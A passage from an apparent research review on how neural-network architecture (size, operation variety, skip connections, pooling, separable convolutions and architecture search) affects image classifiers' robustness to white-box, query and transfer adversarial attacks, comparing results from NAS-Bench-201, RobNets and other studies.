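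Huang and colleagues applied the same rule to VGG-11, DenseNet-121 and a network built from DARTS cells. All three lost parameters and gained 0.4 to 0.8 points of PGD accuracy. The DARTS network shrank from 6.58 to 2.53 million parameters while the operations in its cells stayed the same, so neither of the hypothesis's two quantities predicts its gain in robustness. The benefit may not extend to harder data. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a narrowed last stage and the usual number of parameters gained 0.7 points of PGD accuracy and 1.2 points of clean accuracy. Under PGD it kept 55% of its clean accuracy, the same share as the ordinary ResNet-50.

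Their black-box test used transfer attacks from a ResNet-50 with standard training. They applied three kinds of adversarial training to WRN-34-12 and the largest narrowed network, then attacked each with FGSM, PGD and a third gradient method. The narrowed network was more accurate under attack in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. Its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was also 0.7 to 1.0 points higher, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. Under PGD, both networks kept 97.4% to 98.0% of their clean accuracy with every kind of training.

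So few pictures fooled either network that the test could hardly have shown a difference between them. As in Djilani and colleagues' tests, an ordinarily trained source was too weak for adversarially trained targets. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, attacks from an ordinarily trained source left the wide adversarially trained network with 86.0% accuracy, while attacks from an adversarially trained source of the same design left it with 64.2%. It is still unknown whether narrowing the last stage helps against a strong transfer attack.

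### Every network in a small search space

All these experiments change a network's size or proportions and leave its set of operations alone. Jung and colleagues used a collection of networks in which the operations vary too. NAS-Bench-201 is a search space small enough for its creators to have trained every design in it. The cell has four nodes: an input, two intermediate nodes that can be called A and B, and an output. Each node receives a connection from every node before it, which makes six connections:

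- input to A
- input to B, and A to B
- input to output, A to output, and B to output.

Each connection carries one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection or "zero", which removes the connection. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 ways to fill the cell, but skip connections and zeros make many of them equivalent, so only 6,466 are distinct. The networks differ only in the repeated cell, and all are trained the same way for 200 epochs.

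Jung and colleagues took the trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and ImageNet16-120, which contains 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. They attacked each network with three white-box attacks (FGSM, 40 steps of PGD, and 100 steps of AutoPGD) and one black-box attack, the Square Attack, with 5,000 iterations per image. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

The size of a network in this space depends on its convolutions. Jung and colleagues count one for each 1×1 convolution and nine for each 3×3 convolution, and call the total, which ranges from 0 to 54, the cell kernel parameters. Networks with higher counts were generally more robust, but the relationship was loose. The 408 distinct networks with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions all have a count of 18, yet their mean adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 21% to 40%. This mean covers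 all four attacks, and the Square Attack contributes about a quarter of it or less, so the range mostly reflects white-box robustness.

The position of the two convolutions seems to explain part of the difference. None of the 20 most robust of these networks had a convolution from input to B or from input to output. The connection from input to A was always a convolution or average pooling. Most of the 20 had one convolution from input to A and the other from A to either B or the output, so the image's channels passed through both in succession. Only two of the 15 ways to place two convolutions on six connections have this form, so it is far more common among the best networks than it would be by chance. Jung and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, since they noticed the pattern after ranking the networks and did not test it on others.

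They also took the network with the highest clean accuracy and changed one operation at a time. Some changes that added parameters improved its mean adversarial accuracy while lowering its clean accuracy. So did replacing the 3×3 convolution between A and B with average pooling, which removes parameters. The pooling result fits the theoretical argument that average pooling shrinks gradients, although it comes from a single network.

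Gradient size predicted the networks' rankings well under FGSM and under other attacks with small budgets. It no longer predicted them well at larger budgets, where the linear approximation fails, especially under AutoPGD.

Rankings under the iterated attacks also failed to carry over between datasets, with rank correlations close to zero or negative. Under FGSM, a design that ranked high on CIFAR-10 tended to rank high on the other two datasets. Operation diversity and parameter count stay practically the same when the dataset changes, so they cannot explain why the rankings under the iterated attacks changed.

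Results under the query attack differed from those under the strongest white-box attack. Jung and colleagues ran several automated searches that looked only for high clean accuracy. The table takes the networks found by one of these, a local search on CIFAR-10, and compares their scores with the best score any network in the search space achieved on each test, at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

| Test | Chosen for clean accuracy (%) | Best in the space (%) |
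|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.65 | 94.68 |
| PGD | 41.17 | 58.85 |
| AutoPGD | 18.74 | 54.02 |
| Square | 69.59 | 73.61 |

Choosing the most accurate networks meant losing 35 points under AutoPGD but only four under the Square Attack. Searching instead for accuracy under FGSM raised the AutoPGD score by about four points and barely changed the Square score. At this budget, resistance to white-box attacks therefore poorly predicts resistance to query-based attacks, and choosing networks for ordinary accuracy achieves most of the possible gain against query-based attacks.

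### How well cheap measures predict robustness

Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, used these results to test directly how well such proxies predict robustness. A zero-cost proxy is a number calculated for a network without training it. The researchers used 15, including the parameter count, the number of arithmetic operations and several measures based on gradients at the initial random weights. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to 80% of the 6,466 networks and tested it on the other 20%.

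The table gives R² on the test networks at a budget of 1/255. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions account for. Predicting the average for every network gives an R² of 0, and worse predictions give a negative R². The first number in each cell is for predictions from all 15 measures, and the number in brackets is for predictions from only the measure the forest relied on most.

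| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 (0.84) | 0.88 (0.41) | 0.65 (−0.31) | 0.66 (0.002) | 0.75 (0.16) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 (0.74) | 0.75 (0.12) | 0.69 (0.09) | 0.73 (0.28) | 0.68 (−0.004) |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.93 (0.61) | 0.65 (−0.003) | 0.84 (0.58) | 0.87 (0.64) | 0.76 (0.44) |

Together, the 15 measures account for 68% to 76% of the variation in accuracy under the Square Attack. Once the training is fixed, a network's design therefore predicts much of its resistance to query-based attacks. A single measure was enough to predict most of the variation in clean accuracy on all three datasets, but under the Square Attack it predicted only 16%, none and 44% of the variation.

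The forest always relied most on a measure based on gradients or on how sensitive the loss is to removing weights, never on parameter count. Lukasik and colleagues found that the simple measures, including parameter count, had some of the highest rank correlations with accuracy. But no measure's correlation was very strong, and the correlations weakened as the white-box attacks became stronger.

Parameter count alone could score higher than the numbers in brackets. Several measures are correlated, so the forest can use one in place of another, and the measure that ranks highest in combination may not be the best on its own. A forest with only one input can also fit noise, which may be why some scores are below zero. It would still be surprising if parameter count alone predicted resistance to query-based attacks well, since 15 measures together, including parameter count, leave about a quarter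 or more of the variation unexplained.

### The same networks with adversarial training

Wu, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial training. Their dataset, NAS-RobBench-201, covers the same 6,466 designs and three image datasets. They trained each design three times on each dataset, starting from different random weights, for 50 epochs on examples made with seven steps of PGD at 8/255. This took about 58,000 training runs and 107,000 GPU hours. They tested each network with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes the Square Attack and white-box methods.

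The designs again differed widely, with accuracies of about 40% to 70% under FGSM on CIFAR-10. Wu, Liu and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to compare their rankings of the designs with those of Jung and colleagues. The rankings agreed closely under FGSM at 8/255, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.38 under PGD at the same budget. A design that resists PGD after ordinary training therefore may not resist it after adversarial training.

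Part of this disagreement is probably noise. The ordinarily trained networks that the local search selected kept less than 19% accuracy under AutoPGD at 1/255. At 8/255, iterated attacks probably reduce most ordinarily trained networks to near-zero accuracy, so small random differences in training could determine their ranking.

With adversarial training, clean accuracy and PGD accuracy ranked the designs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.985, compared with 0.32 after ordinary training. The most robust network in the space kept 48.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and searches guided only by clean accuracy found networks that averaged 47.0% to 47.8%. Parameter count or operation diversity could add little to a prediction that already used clean accuracy. The two rankings agreed less among the best designs than among the worst, so another predictor might still help a designer choose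 among the best.

Rankings also held up well across datasets, unlike the rankings under iterated attacks after ordinary training. This supports the idea that adversarial training reveals stable differences between designs, which are hidden when scores are near zero.

The ten most robust cells on CIFAR-10 resembled one another. The most common operation was a 3×3 convolution on five of the six connections and a skip connection on the sixth, which runs directly from input to output. In Jung and colleagues' dataset, the most robust cells of equal size also had no convolution on that direct connection.

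### The missing test of operation diversity

The most robust adversarially trained cells tend to be large but use few types of operation. A cell with 3×3 convolutions on five connections and a skip connection on the sixth has 45 of the possible 54 kernel parameters, but only two of the possible four types of operation. If variety strongly predicted robustness across this space, the top ten cells should use a wider mix of operations. However, this ranking is based mainly on white-box attacks, and variety might still help among cells of equal size.

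A regression on the number of distinct operations could settle that, but neither Jung and colleagues nor Lukasik and colleagues ran one. None of the 15 zero-cost proxies counts operation types. Wu, Liu and colleagues examined which operations the best cells use on each connection, not how many types they use.

The space has enough variety for such a test. Of its 15,625 cells, counted before removing equivalent ones, 252 contain one type of operation other than "zero", 3,612 contain two, 8,400 contain three and 3,360 contain all four. The remaining cell contains only "zero".

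The regression would have to hold size fixed, because a cell has only six connections and including more types of operation limits how large it can be. A cell with all four types needs at least one pooling operation, one skip connection and one 1×1 convolution, which leaves room for at most three 3×3 convolutions, or 28 kernel parameters in total. A cell with 54 kernel parameters consists only of 3×3 convolutions. Since larger networks tend to be more robust here, a simple correlation could make variety look harmful merely because the most varied cells cannot be the largest.

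Jung and colleagues' 408 networks of equal size avoid this problem. Every cell has two 3×3 convolutions, so it has one, two or three operation types, depending on whether its other four connections include pooling, skip connections, both or neither. The published dataset lists each cell's operations and its accuracy under the Square Attack, so anyone could run this comparison without training a network. The comparison would need to adjust for clean accuracy and for the position of the convolutions, which may matter more than the number of types.

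Even a clear result would test only part of the 2021 hypothesis. NAS-Bench-201 includes two of Devaguptapu and colleagues' five types of operation, average pooling and skip connections, but lacks max pooling, separable convolutions and dilated convolutions. It therefore cannot show whether max pooling, or a smaller share of separable convolutions, helped their random cells.

Jung and colleagues' dataset also contains no transfer attacks, although these would need much less computation than the Square Attack. Once the adversarial examples have been made on a source model, each target classifies each picture once, whereas the Square Attack may query the target 5,000 times per picture. Testing these networks on examples from both plain and varied sources could separate the effect of diversity from that of dissimilarity.

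## Which building blocks change what transfers

"Diversity" can mean two things that need separate tests. Internal variety is the number of operation types within one network, which Devaguptapu and colleagues counted. Source-target difference is how much the target network differs from the attacker's. Two copies of the same varied network, trained from different random weights, have high internal variety but differ little from each other. A network made only of ordinary convolutions and one made only of separable convolutions each have almost no internal variety, but they may differ a good deal from each other.

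Difference can protect a target only against some sources, whereas internal variety, if it works at all, should work against every source.

### Transfer between 69 networks

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of source-target difference. It compares 69 ImageNet networks with clean accuracies between 79% and 83%, so that large accuracy gaps could not distort the results. Forty-seven are convolutional, including eight found by neural architecture search (NAS). The rest are transformers, convolution-transformer hybrids, and networks that mix information with fully connected layers.

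For every pair, they ran 50 steps of PGD on each network at a budget of 8/255 and tried the results on the other. Their similarity score is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\ln\max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\;\frac{100}{2n}\sum_{x}\big(\mathbb{1}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbb{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\big)\Big\}$$

n is the number of pictures that both networks classify correctly, x_A is the adversarial example made on A from picture x, and each 𝟙 equals 1 if the network errs and 0 if it doesn't. The small constant ε_s avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Suppose both networks classify 2,000 pictures correctly, A's examples fool B on 300 of them (15%), and B's examples fool A on 500 (25%). The average is 20%, so the score is ln 20, or about 3.0. The maximum score is ln 100, or about 4.6.

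This definition counts two networks as similar if attacks transfer between them, so citing the scores as proof that similarity causes transfer would be circular. The informative result is which design features predict the score. Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, including its base architecture, input layer, normalisation, activation function, kinds of attention and use of depthwise convolution (the first stage of a separable convolution). They then fitted a regression that predicts a pair's score from the components on which the two networks differ. To measure a component's importance, they shuffled its values and recorded how much the predictions changed.

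Base architecture, such as convolutional or transformer, had the most effect on which attacks transferred. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions and attention. Depthwise convolution and similar variants designed for efficiency had little effect.

When Hwang and colleagues grouped the networks by similarity, those with depthwise convolutions fell into different groups. Xception-65 was grouped with the ResNets. ConvNeXt-T was grouped mostly with transformers, which, like it, start by splitting the image into 4×4 patches. EfficientNet-B2 and MixNet-XL were grouped with other networks found by architecture search.

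This weakens one explanation for the 2021 results, that the random cells did better because they had fewer separable convolutions. If having fewer of them reduced transfer by making the networks less like common source models, depthwise convolution should have had a larger effect here. Networks built from DARTS cells also share a base architecture and usually an input layer, so they differ only in the kinds of details that had little effect.

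Much of base architecture's importance in the regression presumably comes from the contrast between convolutional networks and transformers, which is absent when every network is convolutional. Five of the eight searched convolutional networks also use depthwise convolution, so some of the effect attributed to "searched" may come from that operation. Because the score averages transfer in both directions and the regression uses only differences between networks, the regression could miss a component that makes every network containing it harder to attack. The study therefore tests the effect of differences between networks rather than variety within one. Its 13 components also leave out skip connections, dilation and parameter count.

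Hwang and colleagues also measured transfer between networks of the same design. The table gives the average scores for ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small transformer, with the equivalent success rate in brackets.

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
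| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 architectures, the average was 2.73, equivalent to 15%. This suggests that architecture matters more than training, although changing only the training method produces 64% of the drop from 4.23 to 2.73 for ResNet-50 and 52% of the corresponding drop for ViT-S. These percentages may overstate the role of training in the main comparison, because the same-design networks included some trained in unusual ways, which Hwang and colleagues excluded from the 69.

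### Similarity of internal activations

If a target is safer when it differs from the network used to craft the attack, a similarity measure that doesn't use attacks should also predict transfer. Klause and Bunzel tested this on 20 ready-made convolutional networks, from AlexNet to RegNet, with 14 attack settings. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two layers by checking whether they treat the same pairs of pictures as alike. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and averaging it over all pairs of layers gave scores between 0.32 and 0.57 for whole networks. They also introduced a measure that averages only over layers at similar relative depths.

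Neither measure predicted transfer consistently. There were hints of a correlation for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets but none for the ResNets and RegNets, and plots of the data did not confirm them. Klause and Bunzel then trained a decision tree to predict success rates from similarity and the number of layers in each network. For transferred examples made with black-box attacks, its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate in 74% of non-targeted cases (where any wrong class counts) and 96% of targeted ones (where the attacker picks the class). For non-targeted PGD and FGSM, only 1.3% of its predictions were that close, and its squared error was 19% higher than that of always predicting the average.

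The successful predictions are weak evidence about similarity. Success rates for the transferred black-box attacks hardly varied between networks, with a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with about 20 for non-targeted PGD and FGSM. The number of layers is also enough to identify most of the 20 networks, so the tree may have learned a typical success rate for each target.

The study also reports that larger targets were easier to fool. The mean attack success rate rises from 79.1% for ResNet-18 to 86.7% for ResNet-152, and from 80.2% for the smallest RegNet to 87.3% for the largest. SqueezeNet has the lowest rate, at 68.0%. Taken at face value, these results are evidence against the part of the hypothesis about parameter count, and they contradict the 2018 experiment in which deeper ResNets were harder to fool.

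But some of the success rates are strange. Transferred PGD succeeds more often when targeted (75%) than when untargeted (46%), although forcing one chosen class is harder than causing any error. Attacks that search for the smallest change to an image transfer 92% to 94% of the time, a higher rate than attacks achieve on the networks they were made for (87%). The network that is most accurate on ordinary images has the highest "success rate", and the two least accurate have the lowest. These patterns would make sense if the transfer figures were actually the accuracy left after the attack, in which case larger networks would be the harder targets. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain the 87%. The figures are poor evidence for either side until someone checks them.

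### Skip connections

The best-known result on skip connections concerns the source model. In a network that has them, the gradient at each block passes partly through the skip connection and partly through the layers beside it. *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks transfer better when they rely more on the part from the skip connections. This raised the success rate of attacks crafted on ResNet-18 from 52.5% to 62.1% against VGG-19 and from 23.2% to 28.9% against Inception-v3. For attacks crafted on DenseNet-201, the success rate against Inception-v3 rose from 36.0% to 65.5%. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual one.

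The experiment used the same trained source network before and after the change, so it shows what an attacker can gain from a source's skip connections but not whether they help or harm a target. The effect may not be specific to skip connections. In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) extended the method to networks found by neural architecture search (NAS) and to Inception networks, which have no skip connections but do have parallel routes of different lengths. Transfer improved in almost all cases, so the useful feature may be a short route through the network.

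No study appears to have trained one convolutional network with and without skip connections and compared how well attacks transfer to each version. The closest comparison is between two targets in the tables of Wu, Wang and colleagues, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Inception-ResNet-v2 adds skip connections to Inception blocks, and the two networks have similar accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ten-step PGD attacks crafted on ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v4 on 21.0% of pictures and Inception-ResNet-v2 on 19.1%. When the attacks were crafted on DenseNet-201, the rates were 31.8% and 25.9%. Across all the attacks crafted on these two sources, Inception-ResNet-v2 was harder to fool in all 16 comparisons, by 1.6 to 9.8 percentage points.

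Both source networks also have skip connections. If sharing that feature made transfer easier, Inception-ResNet-v2 should have been the easier target, so this result suggests that skip connections protect a network directly rather than by making it different from the source. But the result comes from one pair of networks, and Inception-ResNet-v2 also has about 30% more parameters. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also reports a benefit from skip connections, in an unusual kind of network that computes its layers' outputs by repeated refinement.

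### Max pooling and average pooling

Swapping one kind of pooling for the other changes the operation but not the parameter count. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made this swap in the target model. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed only the final pooling, which reduces each channel to one number. They repeated the comparison with channels of different sizes. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step white-box PGD, in per cent.

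| Channel size before pooling | Average: clean | Average: PGD | Max: clean | Max: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 78.53 | 49.05 | 79.36 | 47.30 |
| 4×4 (standard) | 82.56 | 53.50 | 81.49 | 53.29 |
| 8×8 | 84.13 | 55.37 | 81.12 | 52.87 |
| 16×16 | 82.65 | 54.96 | 78.59 | 50.17 |

Choosing between max and average pooling makes almost no difference in the standard network. With larger channels (8×8 and 16×16), average pooling is 2.5 and 4.8 points more accurate under PGD, but it is also more accurate on unaltered images. At 8×8, both versions keep about 65% of their clean accuracy under PGD. At 16×16, average pooling keeps 66% and max pooling keeps 64%.

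Average pooling has a clearer theoretical advantage against random noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that averaging k values divides the variance of independent noise by k, whereas max pooling shifts the output upwards on average. However, an attacker's changes are not independent. Average pooling loses its advantage against an attack that can push a whole window in one direction, because if every value rises by the same amount, the mean and the maximum both rise by that amount.

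In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, average pooling made networks more robust but max pooling did not. *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022) found evidence that max pooling can help. Replacing the four max-pooling layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet with small convolutions, or with strided ones (which move more than one pixel at a time), lowered accuracy under white-box FGSM. Larger convolutions restored the original accuracy but more than doubled the number of parameters. FGSM is a weak test, so this is modest support for the idea that max pooling helped the random cells of 2021, all of which contained it. None of these pooling studies measured transfer.

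### Separable and dilated convolutions

*Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2021) gives the most direct comparison of target models with and without separable convolutions. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 had 51.55% accuracy under 100 steps of white-box PGD, and a version with separable convolutions had 48.52%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 82.41% to 80.12%, so the share of clean accuracy that remained under attack dropped only from 63% to 61%. The separable version was about an eighth of the size (5.5 megabytes instead of 42.6), and the difference in size alone could explain the loss.

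A second experiment in the same paper suggests that size is more likely the cause. Dbouk and Shanbhag generalized separable convolutions to use several filters per channel instead of one, then used them to approximate the convolutions in trained networks. ResNet-18 shrank to 29.1 megabytes and still had 50.98% accuracy under PGD. VGG-16 shrank by half, and its accuracy rose from 48.92% to 49.56%. The networks kept their robustness because the new layers computed nearly the same thing as the old ones, even though the type of operation had changed.

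No study appears to isolate the effect of dilated convolution in either the source or the target network. *Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses "dilation" to mean attaching an extra architecture to an existing network. Comparing DARTS cells can't isolate the effect, because the dilated convolutions available in DARTS are also separable. A simple experiment could, since changing the dilation rate adds no weights. A researcher could train the same network with and without dilation and attack both versions from several sources.

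### Mixing operations or being unlike the source

Internal variety can't protect a network by itself. This follows from Dbouk and Shanbhag's mathematics. With nine filters per channel, the general separable form can reproduce any 3×3 convolution exactly. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels then has 42,048 weights instead of 36,864. Rewriting half the layers of a plain network this way adds a new type of operation and more parameters, but it doesn't change the network's output or gradients for any picture. Every white-box, transfer or query attack will therefore succeed exactly as often as before.

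If variety or size does predict resistance, it must be because training finds different functions for different designs. The single-operation experiments suggest that this happens, but most of the effects are a few points, several come with changes in size or clean accuracy, and nearly all were measured under white-box attacks. The effects also depend on the operation added. Average pooling seems to increase resistance slightly, while separable convolutions seem to reduce it slightly unless the network keeps its size. None of this evidence suggests that combining operations works better than using the best one alone.

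The evidence that architectural differences reduce transfer is stronger. The 18-network study found that attacks transfer best between networks of the same family, and Hwang and colleagues traced much of the variation between designs to a few large features. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that shallow sources worked better against the fairly shallow VGG-19, while deeper sources tended to work better against deeper targets. They suspected that the similarity between source and target was the reason.

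A defender can't rely on this protection, because an attacker can use several source models at once. When Wu, Wang and colleagues ran PGD on ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 together, the resulting examples fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 53.9% of pictures. Examples made with ResNet-152 alone fooled it on 19.1%, and those made with DenseNet-201 alone fooled it on 25.9%.

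## Automated searches for robust architectures

If complexity makes networks harder to attack, a search that rewards robustness should produce larger or more varied networks than a search that rewards only accuracy. The most direct test is to run the same search with each reward and compare the resulting networks. Two studies did this and reported network sizes. Rewarding robustness produced larger networks in one study and smaller networks in the other. Variety is harder to judge because several searches include only one or two types of operation.

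### Searches scored on stored examples

Attacking every candidate network separately is slow. *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (Vargas and Kotyan, 2019) instead tested every candidate on the same 2,812 adversarial examples, made in advance using four source models: a ResNet, two defended networks, and CapsNet, which groups its neurons into "capsules". Some examples changed one to ten pixels by any amount, and others changed many pixels slightly.

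The search could combine convolutions and fully connected layers in any order. It started with 25 random networks and made mutated copies of them. A copy replaced the most similar existing network if it scored higher. The score was clean accuracy plus accuracy on the stored examples. Vargas and Kotyan also used this score with two existing search methods, DeepArchitect and SMASH. The table gives the winning networks' accuracies in per cent.

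| Search | Reward | Clean | Stored examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vargas and Kotyan | Accuracy only | 83 | 53 |
| Vargas and Kotyan | Both | 82 | 58 |
| Vargas and Kotyan, convolutions only | Both | 75 | 55 |
| DeepArchitect | Accuracy only | 89 | 21 |
| DeepArchitect | Both | 75 | 25 |
| SMASH | Accuracy only | 96 | 11 |
| SMASH | Both | 77 | 18 |

Rewarding robustness added only four to seven points. When all three searches rewarded accuracy alone, the new one still led the older ones by 32 to 42 points, so most of the gap comes from the kinds of network each search could find. Variety explains little of the gap. When the search excluded fully connected layers, its winner scored three points lower on the stored examples and seven points lower on clean pictures. Its accuracy on the stored examples was 73% of its clean accuracy, compared with 71% for the more varied winner.

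Most convolutions in that more varied winner had few filters. It had four fully connected layers between convolutions, each with more outputs than inputs, followed by several parallel paths. Vargas and Kotyan give no parameter count. During the search, the average number of layers fell steeply and then rose slowly, staying below its starting level, while the number of connections between blocks grew. They say the winner rivals adversarial training, but they didn't test any hand-made network on the stored examples. A ResNet would have been at a disadvantage on those examples, since many were chosen because they fooled a ResNet.

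In *RoCo-NAS*, Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues used 9,791 stored examples from DenseNet, LeNet, ResNet and VGG-16, and added a goal of low computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps needed to classify one picture. Their networks had three blocks of up to six nodes, and every node was the same 3×3 convolution. The search could change only the number of nodes and their connections, so the networks differed little in operation diversity.

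They ran the search with and without the robustness goal and compared the resulting architectures that needed the least computation. Those from the robust search had up to eight times as many parameters, and robustness rose with FLOPs under several attacks. This is what the parameter half of the hypothesis predicts. The lightest architecture from the robust search classified 82.15% of the stored examples correctly, against 75.77% for the lightest from the other search, but its clean accuracy was also higher (95.80% against 92.80%).

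Geraeinejad and colleagues also compared two networks of nearly equal size, one from each search. The robust search's network had 3.13 million parameters and kept 56.56% accuracy under a weak white-box PGD attack. The other had 3.27 million and kept 50.96%, so size was not the whole explanation. However, this is a single pair, and the study does not report either network's clean accuracy or include a hand-designed network.

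### A search for misaligned gradients

Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, aimed at transfer directly. They trained each candidate to classify pictures while pointing its input gradients away from those of a fixed ResNet-34. The training loss was

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{g(x)\cdot g_r(x)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g_r(x)\|}$$

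where g is the candidate's gradient, g_r is the ResNet-34's, N is the number of pictures, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is the average cosine between the two gradients, the same alignment that governs transfer in the linear approximation.

The search could add, change or remove convolutions, strided convolutions, pooling, and blocks that add or concatenate earlier outputs. A candidate's score was the lower of its clean accuracy and its accuracy on PGD examples from the ResNet-34. After 50 generations, the best network had 81.09% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.40% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 and 80.82% for one trained with the misalignment term. The table gives percentage accuracy on transferred examples.

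| Source | ResNet-34, ordinary | ResNet-34, misaligned | Evolved, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 23.10 | 42.90 | 54.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 36.84 | 47.40 | 53.99 |
| DenseNet | 36.67 | 48.44 | 53.93 |
| VGG | 42.98 | 52.35 | 55.23 |
| SqueezeNet | 44.23 | 52.48 | 55.09 |

The 23.10% is not a transfer result, because the examples were made on that same ResNet-34. The last two columns are the fairer comparison. The evolved network leads by 11.2 points on examples from the source used in the search and by 2.6 to 6.6 points on examples from the other four. Its advantage therefore carries over to sources that the search never used, though part of it is specific to the ResNet-34.

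It is unclear how much of this comes from the architecture. The evolved network received 1,000 extra epochs of training, and Operiano and colleagues report no results for an evolved network trained without the misalignment term. They also give no parameter counts. The evolved network has skip connections, but the study does not compare its variety with the ResNet's.

In a smaller experiment with only 10,000 training pictures, the evolved networks were more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, 63.17% against 57.80% for the first network. This result, which Operiano and colleagues call counter-intuitive, is consistent with the linear approximation. If the cosine is negative, a step that raises the source's loss lowers the target's. This exposes a weakness in the method, because by the same reasoning an attacker could raise the target's loss by subtracting the perturbation instead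 of adding it. They did not test this attack or a query attack.

### Searches with adversarial training

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) asked whether larger networks are more robust because they have more parameters or because they are more accurate on clean images. They used reinforcement learning to search for cells, with a program that proposed designs and learned from their scores. Each candidate trained for ten epochs on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, and its score was its accuracy under white-box FGSM.

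Contrary to Geraeinejad and colleagues' result, the robust searches produced smaller networks than a search for clean accuracy alone. The two robust searches, which used different attacks for training, produced networks with 2.3 and 3.5 million parameters, while the search for clean accuracy produced one with 4.9 million. Among 9,360 candidates from one robust search, adversarial accuracy was only weakly related to parameter count but strongly related to clean accuracy. Even so, candidates with more than 85% clean accuracy differed by up to 22 percentage points in adversarial accuracy. Training candidates for only ten epochs may favour small networks that learn quickly, so the weak link with size might not hold after full training.

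Cubuk and colleagues also attacked the 3.5-million-parameter winner with PGD examples from a separately trained copy of itself. The network's accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 64.2% for the wide ResNet of Mądry and colleagues in a similar test. These figures are 80% and 74% of the networks' respective clean accuracies. However, the wide ResNet was trained only on adversarial examples, so the training method may account for the difference.

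In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues reduced the candidate operations to a 3×3 separable convolution, a skip connection and "zero" (no connection). Each of a cell's 14 connections could use either operation, both or neither, which gives 28 on-off choices. They trained one large network containing every option, drew 1,000 smaller networks from it, and briefly fine-tuned each on adversarial examples.

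Robustness rose with density, the share of the 28 options that a network used. A linear classifier separated the 300 most robust designs from the 300 least robust with 98.7% accuracy on the designs it was fitted to, and nearly all its weights were positive. Half of the options are skip connections, which add no parameters, so a network can become denser without becoming larger. Density is a kind of complexity that the 2021 hypothesis doesn't measure.

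They then built a family of networks, RobNets, and compared them with hand-designed networks given the same adversarial training. RobNet-large repeats one cell design, while RobNet-free allows a different design for each cell. The transfer attack on each network used adversarial examples generated on a separately trained copy of it. Both PGD attacks took 100 steps, and the accuracies are in per cent.

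| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | White-box PGD | Transfer PGD | Transfer ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-free | 5.49 | 82.79 | 52.57 | 63.17 | 76.3 |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 | 78.57 | 49.24 | 59.58 | 75.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 | 82.72 | 47.46 | 59.34 | 71.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 78.38 | 45.10 | 54.28 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.52 | 79.15 | 45.35 | 55.89 | 70.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.48 | 86.43 | 46.90 | 55.68 | 64.4 |

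The larger network resists transfer attacks better in only 2 of the 15 pairs, a Kendall correlation of −0.73. The two RobNets were designed to be robust, so this is not a fair sample of small networks, but the result shows that a designer can gain resistance while cutting parameters. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain, and neither does the variety of operations, since RobNets use only two types in their searched connections.

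Within the RobNet family, larger models still did better. Enlarging RobNet-large to 33.42 million parameters raised white-box accuracy by one percentage point and clean accuracy by seven, so the ratio of white-box to clean accuracy fell from 63% to 59%.

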